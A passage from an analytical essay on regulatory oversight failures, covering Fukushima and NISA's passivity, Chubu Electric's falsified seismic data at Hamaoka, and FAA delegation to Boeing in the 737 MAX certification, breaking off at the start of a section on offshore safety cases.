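One finding concerned earthquake protection. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote guidelines and double-checked NISA's reviews, set stricter standards for earthquake resistance, and NISA asked operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO was supposed to finish its check of Fukushima Daiichi by June 2009, but internally it postponed this until January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement, but it allowed the delay and said that operators should act on their own initiative. By the time of the accident, TEPCO had done none of the required work on units 1 to 3. NAIIC and other investigators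 disagreed about whether the earthquake itself damaged the reactors.

NISA was just as passive about tsunamis. NAIIC found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all electricity there. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, yet it gave no specific instructions. The reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but it decided to study the question further before building anything. TEPCO gave NISA this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

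The worst evidence concerns station blackout, the loss of all the alternating-current power that a plant needs to run its main cooling pumps. At Fukushima it lasted for days. Regulators had told the power companies that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, because one was improbable and other measures were in place. They then asked the companies to write the justification. That request was made in 1992, during a Nuclear Safety Commission review and before NISA existed, but NISA later ignored several requests for the evidence, and NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get it.

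So although the government had licensed the plant, TEPCO decided when to reinforce it and whether to prepare for a larger tsunami. This was self-acceptance with very little challenge, partly because the law before 2012 gave the government no clear power to make a licensed plant meet new standards. NISA relied instead on requests that an operator could put off. But a regulator can ask parliament for a missing power, or at least disclose that an operator is late. Both sides had reasons to keep quiet. According to NAIIC, TEPCO thought that new rules would disrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulators had committed to the idea that the plants were safe and were reluctant to write rules implying otherwise.

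### Was it capture?

NAIIC called this regulatory capture and said it resulted from the regulators' lack of expertise. The power companies knew much more about their reactors than the officials did, and they negotiated over new rules through a trade body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. Many NISA officials were generalists who moved between posts in METI every few years, so they had little time to learn the subject and could expect to return to a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

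NISA knew about both the reinforcement and tsunami problems and still gave no orders, so ignorance alone can't explain its inaction. Its weak expertise probably mattered more in arguments with operators, because an official who can't assess a tsunami calculation will find it hard to reject a request for more study. Brookings saw no shortage of resources at the regulator, but a well-funded agency can still lack people who understand the evidence.

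NAIIC's chairman offered another explanation in the preface to the English summary, where he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority. In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?*, Ikeda, who heads a Japanese policy institute, points out that the phrase does not appear in the preface to the Japanese report, which is the official version. That preface attributes the accident to regulatory capture that politicians, officials and businessmen created during the decades of rapid growth. It mentions seniority and lifetime employment, but not obedience.

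Ikeda accepts that the industry captured the regulator but rejects the cultural explanation. He argues that if the cause were peculiar to the Japanese, plants everywhere else would be safe, and he thinks American power companies lobby even harder than Japanese ones. American officials also suspected a serious problem at Davis-Besse and did not order a shutdown, which supports his argument. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares four inquiries into the accident, including TEPCO's own. It leaves the preface out of its analysis because the preface did not necessarily represent the views of all the commission's members. It also finds that the four inquiries broadly agreed on the fundamental problems, although each had begun amid suspicion that the others would be biased.

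Ikeda also disputes some of the evidence of capture. NAIIC reported that power companies had tried to steer research and expert opinion towards looser radiation protection. He replies that most radiation biologists already considered the international recommendations too strict, and that the commission never checked whether Japan's standards were too lax. His objection is reasonable, because a regulator's agreement with an industry is evidence of capture only if there were good grounds to disagree, as there were in the case of the tsunami.

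### A more independent regulator

The NRA began work in September 2012. In a critical talk, Mitsuta (2026), in *Nuclear Regulation in Decline*, lists the main changes that were meant to protect it from the industry and its allies in government:

- It is a commission under Article 3 of Japan's law on government organisation, which lets it make decisions without a minister's approval.
- A "no-return rule" bars its staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power.
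- It has a duty of transparency, and it publishes the minutes of its review meetings.
- It took over safety functions that several bodies had previously shared.

The Diet also gave the NRA the power, which NISA had lacked, to apply new standards to existing plants. In 2013 the NRA issued much stricter standards, and no reactor can restart until its operator has satisfied the NRA that it meets them. Under NISA, plants kept running while their operators put off the work needed to meet new standards.

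Expertise was harder to create by law. *Lessons From Fukushima* put the NRA's staff at about 500, compared with about 3,000 at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Japan had about half as many reactors at the time, so the NRA had roughly a third as many staff per reactor. The NRA roughly doubled in size in 2014, when it absorbed a technical support organisation.

The NRA's handling of the Tsuruga 2 reactor suggests that it can refuse an application. In 2020 the operator, Japan Atomic Power, submitted drilling records in which it had changed the description of some material from "unconsolidated" to "consolidated" without explanation. The change mattered because loose material could indicate that a fault had moved fairly recently. *Tsuruga review to resume* (Jiji Press, 2022) reports that the company said it had merely entered the results of later, more detailed observation. The NRA halted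 the review in August 2021 and resumed it in October 2022, after finding no intent to falsify. It halted the review again in April 2023 because of more faulty documents. NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka told reporters that four years without a proper review was highly undesirable, and that the company still had no adequate system for checking its paperwork (NRA, 2023). In November 2024 the NRA rejected the application, its first refusal under the new rules, because the company could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

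Mitsuta, of the environmental group FoE Japan, thinks the NRA is much less strict than it appears. She says that it meets repeatedly with operators and their trade body but never with critical experts or citizens' groups, and that it coaches applicants until they pass. She also complains that its reviews start from the operator's own assessments. A citizens' group that is suing over old reactors says the NRA never checked the original data from metal samples that show how the reactor vessel at Takahama 1 is ageing.

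Mitsuta also objects to the removal of the 40-year limit on reactor lifetimes from the nuclear safety law. The government made this change in 2023 and moved control over operating periods to a law that METI administers. The NRA's commissioners had agreed to it by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist in charge of earthquake reviews, voted against it. The industry therefore had little reason to favour him, but he was presiding when the NRA accepted Hamaoka's earthquake data.

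### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

The Hamaoka nuclear plant stands on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its reactors have been off since 2011. The owner, Chubu Electric, applied in February 2014 to restart unit 4 and in June 2015 to restart unit 3. For each unit, it had to establish the "standard ground motion", the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. If this figure is too low, the plant can be too weak even if engineers do all their later calculations correctly.

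Chubu Electric simulated possible earthquakes with a method that builds a large earthquake out of many small ones and uses random numbers for details that nobody can predict. Each new set of random numbers produces a different wave. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves for each earthquake scenario, averaged them and chose the one closest to the average as the "representative wave". Its 225 scenarios covered three types of earthquake, and 63 of them allowed for the unusually strong shaking recorded around unit 5 in 2009.

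Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* describes two practices that Chubu used instead. Before 2018, the company made many sets of 20 waves and submitted only one set. At some point after that, it began choosing the wave it wanted and then picking 19 others that made this wave look average. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company asked a contractor to select favourable waves from more than 1,000, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

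A simplified example shows why the second method is much more powerful. Suppose that a single number describes the strength of each wave, and that these numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the mean:

- one honest set of 20 waves: average typically within about 2 per cent of the true mean
- 50 sets of 20, submitting only the weakest set: about 5 per cent too low
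- the weakest 20 waves out of 1,000: about 24 per cent too low
- the weakest 20 waves out of 30,000: about 35 per cent too low

These are not estimates of the error at Hamaoka, because real waves vary at many frequencies and Chubu may not have picked the weakest available. But in each case the company could truthfully show that its chosen wave was the closest of the 20 to their average.

The second method may have been a reaction to pressure from the regulator. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports Chubu's explanation that it began using the method after a review meeting in May 2018. The NRA had asked Chubu to assume that the part of the crust where earthquakes start begins 5 kilometres down instead of 8, a harsher assumption for a fault next to the plant. CNIC infers that Chubu then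 looked for waves that would keep the shaking low. If so, the NRA was right to challenge the assumption, but Chubu undid some of the effect in a step that the NRA did not check.

### Why nobody stopped it

An investigating committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of the 225 assessments involved improper conduct, including false explanations and concealment (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026). The committee traced the falsification to about 2012, before the first application (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). Employees raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them.

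The committee did not directly link Chubu's president or chairman to the manipulation. However, ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top management had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the application team over the slow review. *On Reading the Hamaoka Investigation Report* (Wakasugi, 2026), a software engineer's blog post, adds that the whistleblowing line failed, as did checks by specialists outside the department. The committee also found that the work was too specialised for the company's own controls and that the system made misconduct unlikely to come to light.

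The NRA accepted a standard ground motion of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration due to gravity, in September 2023, more than nine years after Chubu first applied. Minutes of the NRA's 1,191st review meeting (2023) list Ishiwatari, seven officials and at least a dozen people from Chubu. The officials questioned the company's assumptions about faults at length, but they saw only the seismic waves that Chubu chose to show them.

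The NRA could have run some of the simulations itself. If it had used the same earthquake model with its own 20 sets of random numbers, a 24 per cent shortfall would have been far too large to be explained by chance. A 5 per cent shortfall would have been hard to detect in one scenario but clear across dozens. The NRA would not have needed to repeat all 225 assessments, because any one picked at random had a 92 per cent chance of being among the 208.

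Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for this failure, because the NRA had demanded harsher assumptions and pursued the tip when it came. It was prepared to refuse a reactor, but it depended on the applicant for the data that would have justified refusal, and greater independence would not have revealed that data. NISA, by contrast, knew about the tsunami risk but had too little skill to win an argument with TEPCO and lacked the will to act, so better calculations would not have made it give orders.

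The approval system still prevented Chubu from running Hamaoka's reactors based on the false figures, because the reactors had to stay off during the review. If Chubu had been free to accept the risk itself and start them up, with the NRA inspecting afterwards, they might have been running for years before the tip arrived.

### What the NRA has done since

The NRA received the tip in February 2025, asked Chubu for documents and an explanation, and began hearings in May. Chubu admitted the practice to the NRA in December and made it public in January 2026, but had continued falsifying records during those months. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that the misconduct after the hearings began affected 69 of the 225 data sets. Because the NRA asked for documents before it inspected, a company it suspected of fraud had time to rewrite the evidence.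 The NRA's inspectors also found that Chubu had kept almost no records of how it arrived at the ground motion.

On 7 January, soon after the admission, the NRA suspended the review, and Yamanaka called the affair "a fabrication of screening data", according to Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). The NRA then inspected Chubu and ordered it to report on what it had done. Lying in response to that order was punishable, but the law had no such penalty for lying in the original application. In May the NRA decided to consider closing this gap. It hopes the government will submit a bill in 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). A penalty would make the consequences of fraud worse for a company that is caught, but Chubu had hidden its method for more than a decade.

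Yamanaka had also raised the possibility of formally rejecting the reactor applications. Chubu withdrew both in September before the NRA could reject them, and the company's president and chairman resigned. Chubu intends to apply again after reforming itself.

The next sanction came from METI, the ministry that had once housed NISA. On 30 October the ministry announced that it considered a business improvement order necessary under the law on electricity companies, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *METI moves towards improvement order for Chubu Electric* (2026). Chubu submitted an improvement plan on 26 November and disciplined seven former executives. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that, among the penalties, the company asked Satoru Katsuno, president when the misconduct occurred, to return half of six months' pay voluntarily. A former head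 of the department that handled the earthquake work is to return half of two years' salary.

The NRA has been less willing to change how it reviews applications. In January Yamanaka said he had no plans to extend the investigation to other operators, because reviews and inspections had found no signs of similar fraud. FoE Japan's *Urgent Request to Suspend Checks at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2026) pointed out that reviews and inspections had not found the fraud at Hamaoka either. The NRA did plan to urge other companies to prepare their documents properly.

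On 24 November Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the Diet, asked the NRA to start running its own analyses as a cross-check. *Call for the NRA to Run Its Own Analyses* (2026), in the party's newspaper Shimbun Akahata, reports that the NRA declined. The NRA could repeat a few randomly chosen simulations for each plant. Duplicating every calculation would take a great many specialists, and an operator might take less care over its own figures if it expected the regulator to correct them, but neither concern counts for much against such a small sample.

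## Boeing 737 MAX certification and delegated approval

At Hamaoka, the regulator saw only the data the applicant chose to show it. American airliner certification has a related weakness, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of the applicant's employees to do part of the review. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The FAA had certified the aircraft without fully understanding that software. After the first crash, it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

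### Approving a design and approving an aircraft

A type certificate approves a design. The manufacturer must show that the design complies with the regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft and confirms at the end of production that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The MCAS fault was in the design, so every MAX had it, no matter how well Boeing built the aircraft.

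In March 2017 the FAA approved the MAX by amending the type certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967, rather than issuing a completely new one. For an amendment, the FAA reviews the parts that have changed and any others those changes affect. The manufacturer can also ask to keep to an older standard where meeting the latest one would be impractical. Boeing used this exception to avoid fitting a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize warnings. FAA engineer Dostert, in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, a paper critical of the agency's managers, notes that Boeing's own justification mentioned three fatal accidents on the previous 737 generation in which flight deck design had played a part. By granting the exception, the FAA accepted that residual risk, partly because of the cost of removing it.

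### How likely a failure may be

FAA guidance sorts failures by their worst effect and sets a rough maximum probability for each class:

| Class of failure | Effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
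| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The class therefore decides how many safeguards a system needs, and it often depends on what the manufacturer assumes pilots will do. Suppose that a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and that 1 crew in 100 fails to recover from the result:

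- crashes with one sensor: 1/100,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million flight hours
- crashes allowed: 1 in 1 billion flight hours
- two independent sensors both wrong in the same hour: 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion

If the manufacturer assumes that every crew will recover, the failure is classified as only "major" and one sensor is enough, but the same design carries 100 times the acceptable risk if 1 crew in 100 fails to recover.

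### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

For decades, the FAA has used outside engineers to make findings. Until the 2000s it relied mainly on individual designees. Many were company employees, but FAA engineers assessed each one and decided how much authority to give them. The designees could also call those engineers directly.

In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it delegates approval authority to a company, which appoints the people who exercise it. About 1,500 Boeing employees held this authority when the FAA certified the MAX. Boeing paid and managed them, and they communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers. This arrangement reduced the number of queries that reached the FAA, which was one of its purposes.

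In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA nevertheless says it has "never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft", which is true in law.

### MCAS and the change of 2016

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position makes the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The first version worked only in tight turns at high speed, activated only when both the angle to the airflow was steep and acceleration was high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

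Much of the internal evidence about what happened next comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling MCAS a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee with FAA authority agreed to this approach. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

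During test flights, Boeing found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved an extension of MCAS to cover this. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time, about four times as far as before, and no longer needed high acceleration to activate. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the extension. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval of the extension with the request to the FAA.

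Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming, as federal guidance allowed, that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The 2016 change made this assumption much more important. The final version of MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so the old limit would have stopped the movement in just over two seconds, while the new limit let it continue for nine. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after the change.

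Boeing already had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. According to the committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in November 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". This was a good reason to test more crews, although one slow response does not show how often crews would fail. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It also never tested how crews would cope with MCAS alongside the other alarms that a false sensor reading would set off.

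Boeing chose to have MCAS use only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two measuring its angle to the airflow. In 2015 a Boeing employee with FAA authority asked whether this left MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure. After a test flight in June 2016, another raised the danger of repeated activation. Colleagues concluded there was "No real requirement violation" and made only minor adjustments. The project's chief engineer told the committee that, when he approved the extension, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

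### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew MCAS existed. Boeing had mentioned it at meetings in 2012 and 2013, but Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing emphasized the engines and other differences from the older 737 more. Boeing then failed to submit certification documents describing the increase in the software's authority, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

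FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the increase, Courthouse News reports, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Delegation can't explain this, because the information had already reached the agency. The FAA first did its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. Several of its engineers said this was also when they first saw a full picture of how the system worked, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

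At least four Boeing employees with FAA authority knew about the ten-second test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required them to. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of the designees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

As at Davis-Besse, the applicant's dishonesty partly excuses the regulator. In a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. The deception Boeing admitted concerned training, however, and does not explain why the FAA's certification engineers understood so little about MCAS.

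### How the delegated share grew

The FAA and Boeing divided the MAX project into about 90 certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020), which audits the FAA, found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans (32 per cent) to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87 per cent) by November 2016, four months before certification.

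Other reviewers put the starting share slightly higher, at 35 of 93 plans or about 40 per cent, but agree that it rose. These counts give every plan equal weight, so they do not show whether the FAA kept the dangerous ones. The FAA delegated at least one dangerous system, MCAS. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the delegated plans included those for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS. The FAA originally kept the safety documents for MCAS but later handed them to Boeing.

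Delegating a growing share of certification work can be reasonable if the regulator understands each part before delegating it. But according to Dostert, a manager in the FAA's Boeing office told the Inspector General that the office had delegated MCAS because of limited resources and a tight schedule. The office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, to oversee about 1,500 Boeing designees across five aircraft families. The FAA over-delegated because it gave up a finding that it had not understood and had too few people to check.

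It also means that nobody at the FAA knowingly accepted the risk from MCAS in 2017. Boeing's engineers had judged the risk small enough to accept, and the FAA issued a certificate that depended on their judgement.

### The risk that the FAA accepted after the first crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. That flight's captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

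On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to cut electric power to the stabiliser if it moved by itself. A draft had named MCAS, but the FAA deleted the name. The MAX kept flying while Boeing began to redesign the software.

In December the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was could lead to 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the fleet. An FAA review board considered the estimate on 11 December. This time the regulator had identified and quantified the residual risk, and it let the aircraft keep flying.

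A lifetime estimate says little about the months before a fix. Suppose that the fleet eventually grows to 4,800 aircraft, each of which flies 90,000 hours in its life, and that 350 aircraft are flying while Boeing works on the software:

- lifetime flying: 4,800 × 90,000 = 432 million hours
- implied crash rate: 15 in 432 million, or about 1 in 29 million hours
- flying in the next six months: 350 × 1,500 = 525,000 hours
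- chance of another crash in those six months: about 1 in 55

This rate is about 35 times the limit for catastrophic failures, and the passengers who faced the risk did not know about it. An official who trusted the estimate might still have considered a 2 per cent chance of a crash over six months tolerable for a short time, given the disruption of grounding hundreds of aircraft.

The FAA had good reason to suspect that the estimate was too optimistic. At the same rate, the chance of any crash in the MAX's first 17 months would also have been only 1 or 2 per cent, yet one had happened. The FAA had since warned pilots, but relying on that warning still meant assuming that crews would quickly recognise the problem, which the crash had just called into question.

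On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its pilots cut power to the stabiliser, but at high speed they could not move it back by hand. After they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union and Canada followed. The FAA waited until 13 March, saying it lacked the data to justify a grounding. Dostert disputes this, writing that the FAA's Seattle certification office had done an analysis that favoured grounding and sent it to senior managers in Washington. He contrasts the delay with 1979, when the FAA grounded the DC-10 after a crash until it knew the cause. As at Davis-Besse, the regulator wanted proof of danger before stopping an activity it had already approved.

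It is also unclear how high up the FAA anyone knowingly accepted the risk. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, told House investigators in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. A later Inspector General's report, summarised by HSToday, found that the FAA broadly followed its own process for assessing risk after the crashes, but also identified gaps.

### Did delegation fail, or the FAA's ability to check it?

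The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight, and accused the agency of regulatory capture. It documented cases of FAA managers overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In an FAA survey, 56 per cent of respondents in the agency's certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, which gives the charge some support. But only a quarter of the staff invited to take the wider survey responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

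In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the United States and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA's Boeing office might have too few engineers for its work and that those engineers might not have been involved enough to judge whether the MAX complied. It also found that Boeing's procedures made it harder for its designees to speak freely to the FAA. The panel recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas.

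*Official Report of the Special Committee* (January 2020) offered the main defence of the certification system. It was written by the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of aviation and safety experts. The Secretary of Transportation had appointed the panel and asked it to suggest improvements rather than find fault. The panel called the system effective and said that the delegated share of the MAX project had changed as the FAA grew more confident in the design and in Boeing. Experts told the panel that requiring a completely new type certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. This is plausible for MCAS, which was new and subject to review anyway. The panel recommended closer attention to how a changed part interacts with the rest of an aircraft.

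The panel's statistics are less convincing. It pointed out that deaths on American airlines had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. But 1996 was an exceptionally bad year, and the 2019 figure leaves out all the victims of the MAX crashes because they were flying with foreign airlines. American airline safety also depends on training, maintenance and air traffic control, so these figures can't show whether the FAA was delegating approval of the right parts of a new design.

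The practical argument for delegation is stronger. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, testified that the agency would need 10,000 more engineers to do all the work itself, at a cost of $1.8 billion. The FAA's certification service has about 1,300 technical staff. Dostert replies that the FAA certified the Boeing 757, 767 and 777 with fewer people in its Seattle office than it had by the time of the MAX. The FAA still used designees for those aircraft, but its own engineers selected and supervised them. His example supports closer supervision rather than an end to delegation.

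The evidence points mainly to inadequate checking. The FAA could have kept approval of MCAS for itself but delegated it. Its flight-test staff knew that MCAS's authority had been increased, but its certification engineers did not, which could have happened without any delegation. FAA officials also made the decision to keep the MAX flying in December 2018. But the form of delegation made checking harder because it removed direct contact between designees and FAA engineers. Under the older arrangement, an employee worried about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor could at least have called someone at the FAA who understood the issue.

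Taking back delegated work does not guarantee a regulator's independence. When the FAA recertified the MAX in 2020, it made the findings of compliance itself. The redesigned MCAS compared both angle-of-attack sensors and could activate only once per event, and pilots had to train in a simulator. However, Republican staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation reported that their investigation had found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA said many of the report's allegations were unsubstantiated.

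### The 2020 act

In October 2018, three weeks before the Lion Air crash, a new law had pushed the FAA to delegate more. According to Dostert, it required the agency to leave findings with an authorised company unless it could prove a need to keep them. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 reversed direction. Its main provisions addressed particular failures in the MAX project:

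- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes to systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on safety-critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- The FAA must approve individual company designees and give them FAA safety advisers to talk to.
- Manufacturers must run formal safety management systems.

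Carrying this out took longer. The *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*, published in December 2021 by the same Senate committee's Democratic staff, found that the FAA had missed several deadlines, including one for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff. The FAA's Boeing office still had only 25 engineers and technical project managers. In 2022 the FAA required companies to report any interference with designees and confirmed that designees could speak to its officials at any time. It did not finish the rule on safety management systems until 2024.

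*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (Department of Transportation OIG, 2021) contains 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The Inspector General's website lists two as still open. One is to update the rule on changed products so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs, which was the problem with MCAS.

### The door plug

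On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and not put the bolts back, and Boeing had no record of the work.

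This was a production fault, so the airworthiness certificate should have been the last safeguard. FAA inspectors had been issuing these certificates for the MAX since 2019, when the agency withdrew that authority from Boeing's designees. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems (FAA, 2025). The inspectors could not see missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall, and the paperwork gave them no reason to look. An inspector who checks the finished aircraft may catch fewer faults than one who watches the assembly.

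The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 act published 53 recommendations on Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated authority.

### Giving authority back

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. From 29 September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA used the time it saved to put more inspectors on critical stages of assembly.

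The alternating weeks also allowed a comparison between inspectors. The same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so a large difference in recorded faults would probably have reflected who was inspecting. If Boeing's designees had been letting problems through, they should have reported fewer faults. The FAA (2026) announced in July that the findings had been comparable over eight months, and on 20 July it restored Boeing's authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

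The FAA published no figures with the announcement. Boeing's designees knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they may be less careful once the comparison ends, especially since Boeing pays them. Field experiments in other industries have found that who pays a checker affects what the checker reports. The comparison could also easily miss rare faults. If 1 aircraft in 1,000 left the line with a dangerous defect, a sample of 200 would have an 82 per cent chance of containing none. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Boeing handles ordinary faults as strictly as the FAA does, but it can't show much about rare ones such as missing bolts.

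The FAA has been more cautious about designs. On 3 August 2026 it approved the MAX-7, the smallest version, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors, crew alerting and other new or safety-critical features. These include the areas where it had relied too much on Boeing when it certified the first MAX.

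One of the required changes also concerned an assumption about pilots, that they would remember to switch off the engine anti-ice system. Boeing had found that the system could overheat the engine inlet if it ran for too long in dry air, and that the heat might break up the surrounding structure. In 2023 the FAA told crews of the MAX versions already in service to switch the system off within five minutes of leaving icy conditions. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the FAA could certify the MAX-7 with the same fault and rely on its pilots to do the same. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after the door plug blew out, and the FAA approved the MAX-7 only with a redesigned system.

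## Offshore oil and gas in Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway both make the operator of an offshore platform responsible for its risks, but they give the regulator different powers. A British operator may not start production until the regulator has accepted its safety case. A Norwegian operator sets its own limits for major accident risk and needs the regulator's consent to start, which the regulator insists is not an approval. In the United States, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, the agency that approved drilling plans and permits also collected the government's oil revenue.

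### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was a production platform in the British North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump that handled condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, and fitted a metal plate over the opening. That evening a second pump failed, and the night shift started the first one without knowing that its valve was missing. Condensate leaked past the plate and exploded. The walls nearby could resist fire but not blast, and two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into pipelines connected to Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 people. Many died from smoke in the accommodation block while waiting for a helicopter rescue that never came.

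Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that Occidental's permit system should have warned the night shift about the valve. A worker had already died on the platform in September 1987 after a similar failure of permits and shift handovers, and Occidental had pleaded guilty to safety offences. A government inspector visited in June 1988, the month before the disaster, and missed the weakness in the permit system. Cullen called such inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use".

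The inspectors belonged to the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. After Cullen's report, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE, the workplace safety regulator, as Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported. The government also accepted all 106 of his recommendations, including that every operator submit a safety case for each installation.

The new regulator got far more money and staff. Barrell (1992), who headed HSE's new offshore division when he wrote *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, reported that the division's annual budget would rise from £13 million to £35 million in four years. The division had started with about 100 people in April 1991 and planned to have 400 by April 1994. This expansion might have improved safety even under the old rules, so any claim that safety cases led to later improvements has to account for it.

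### What a British safety case must show

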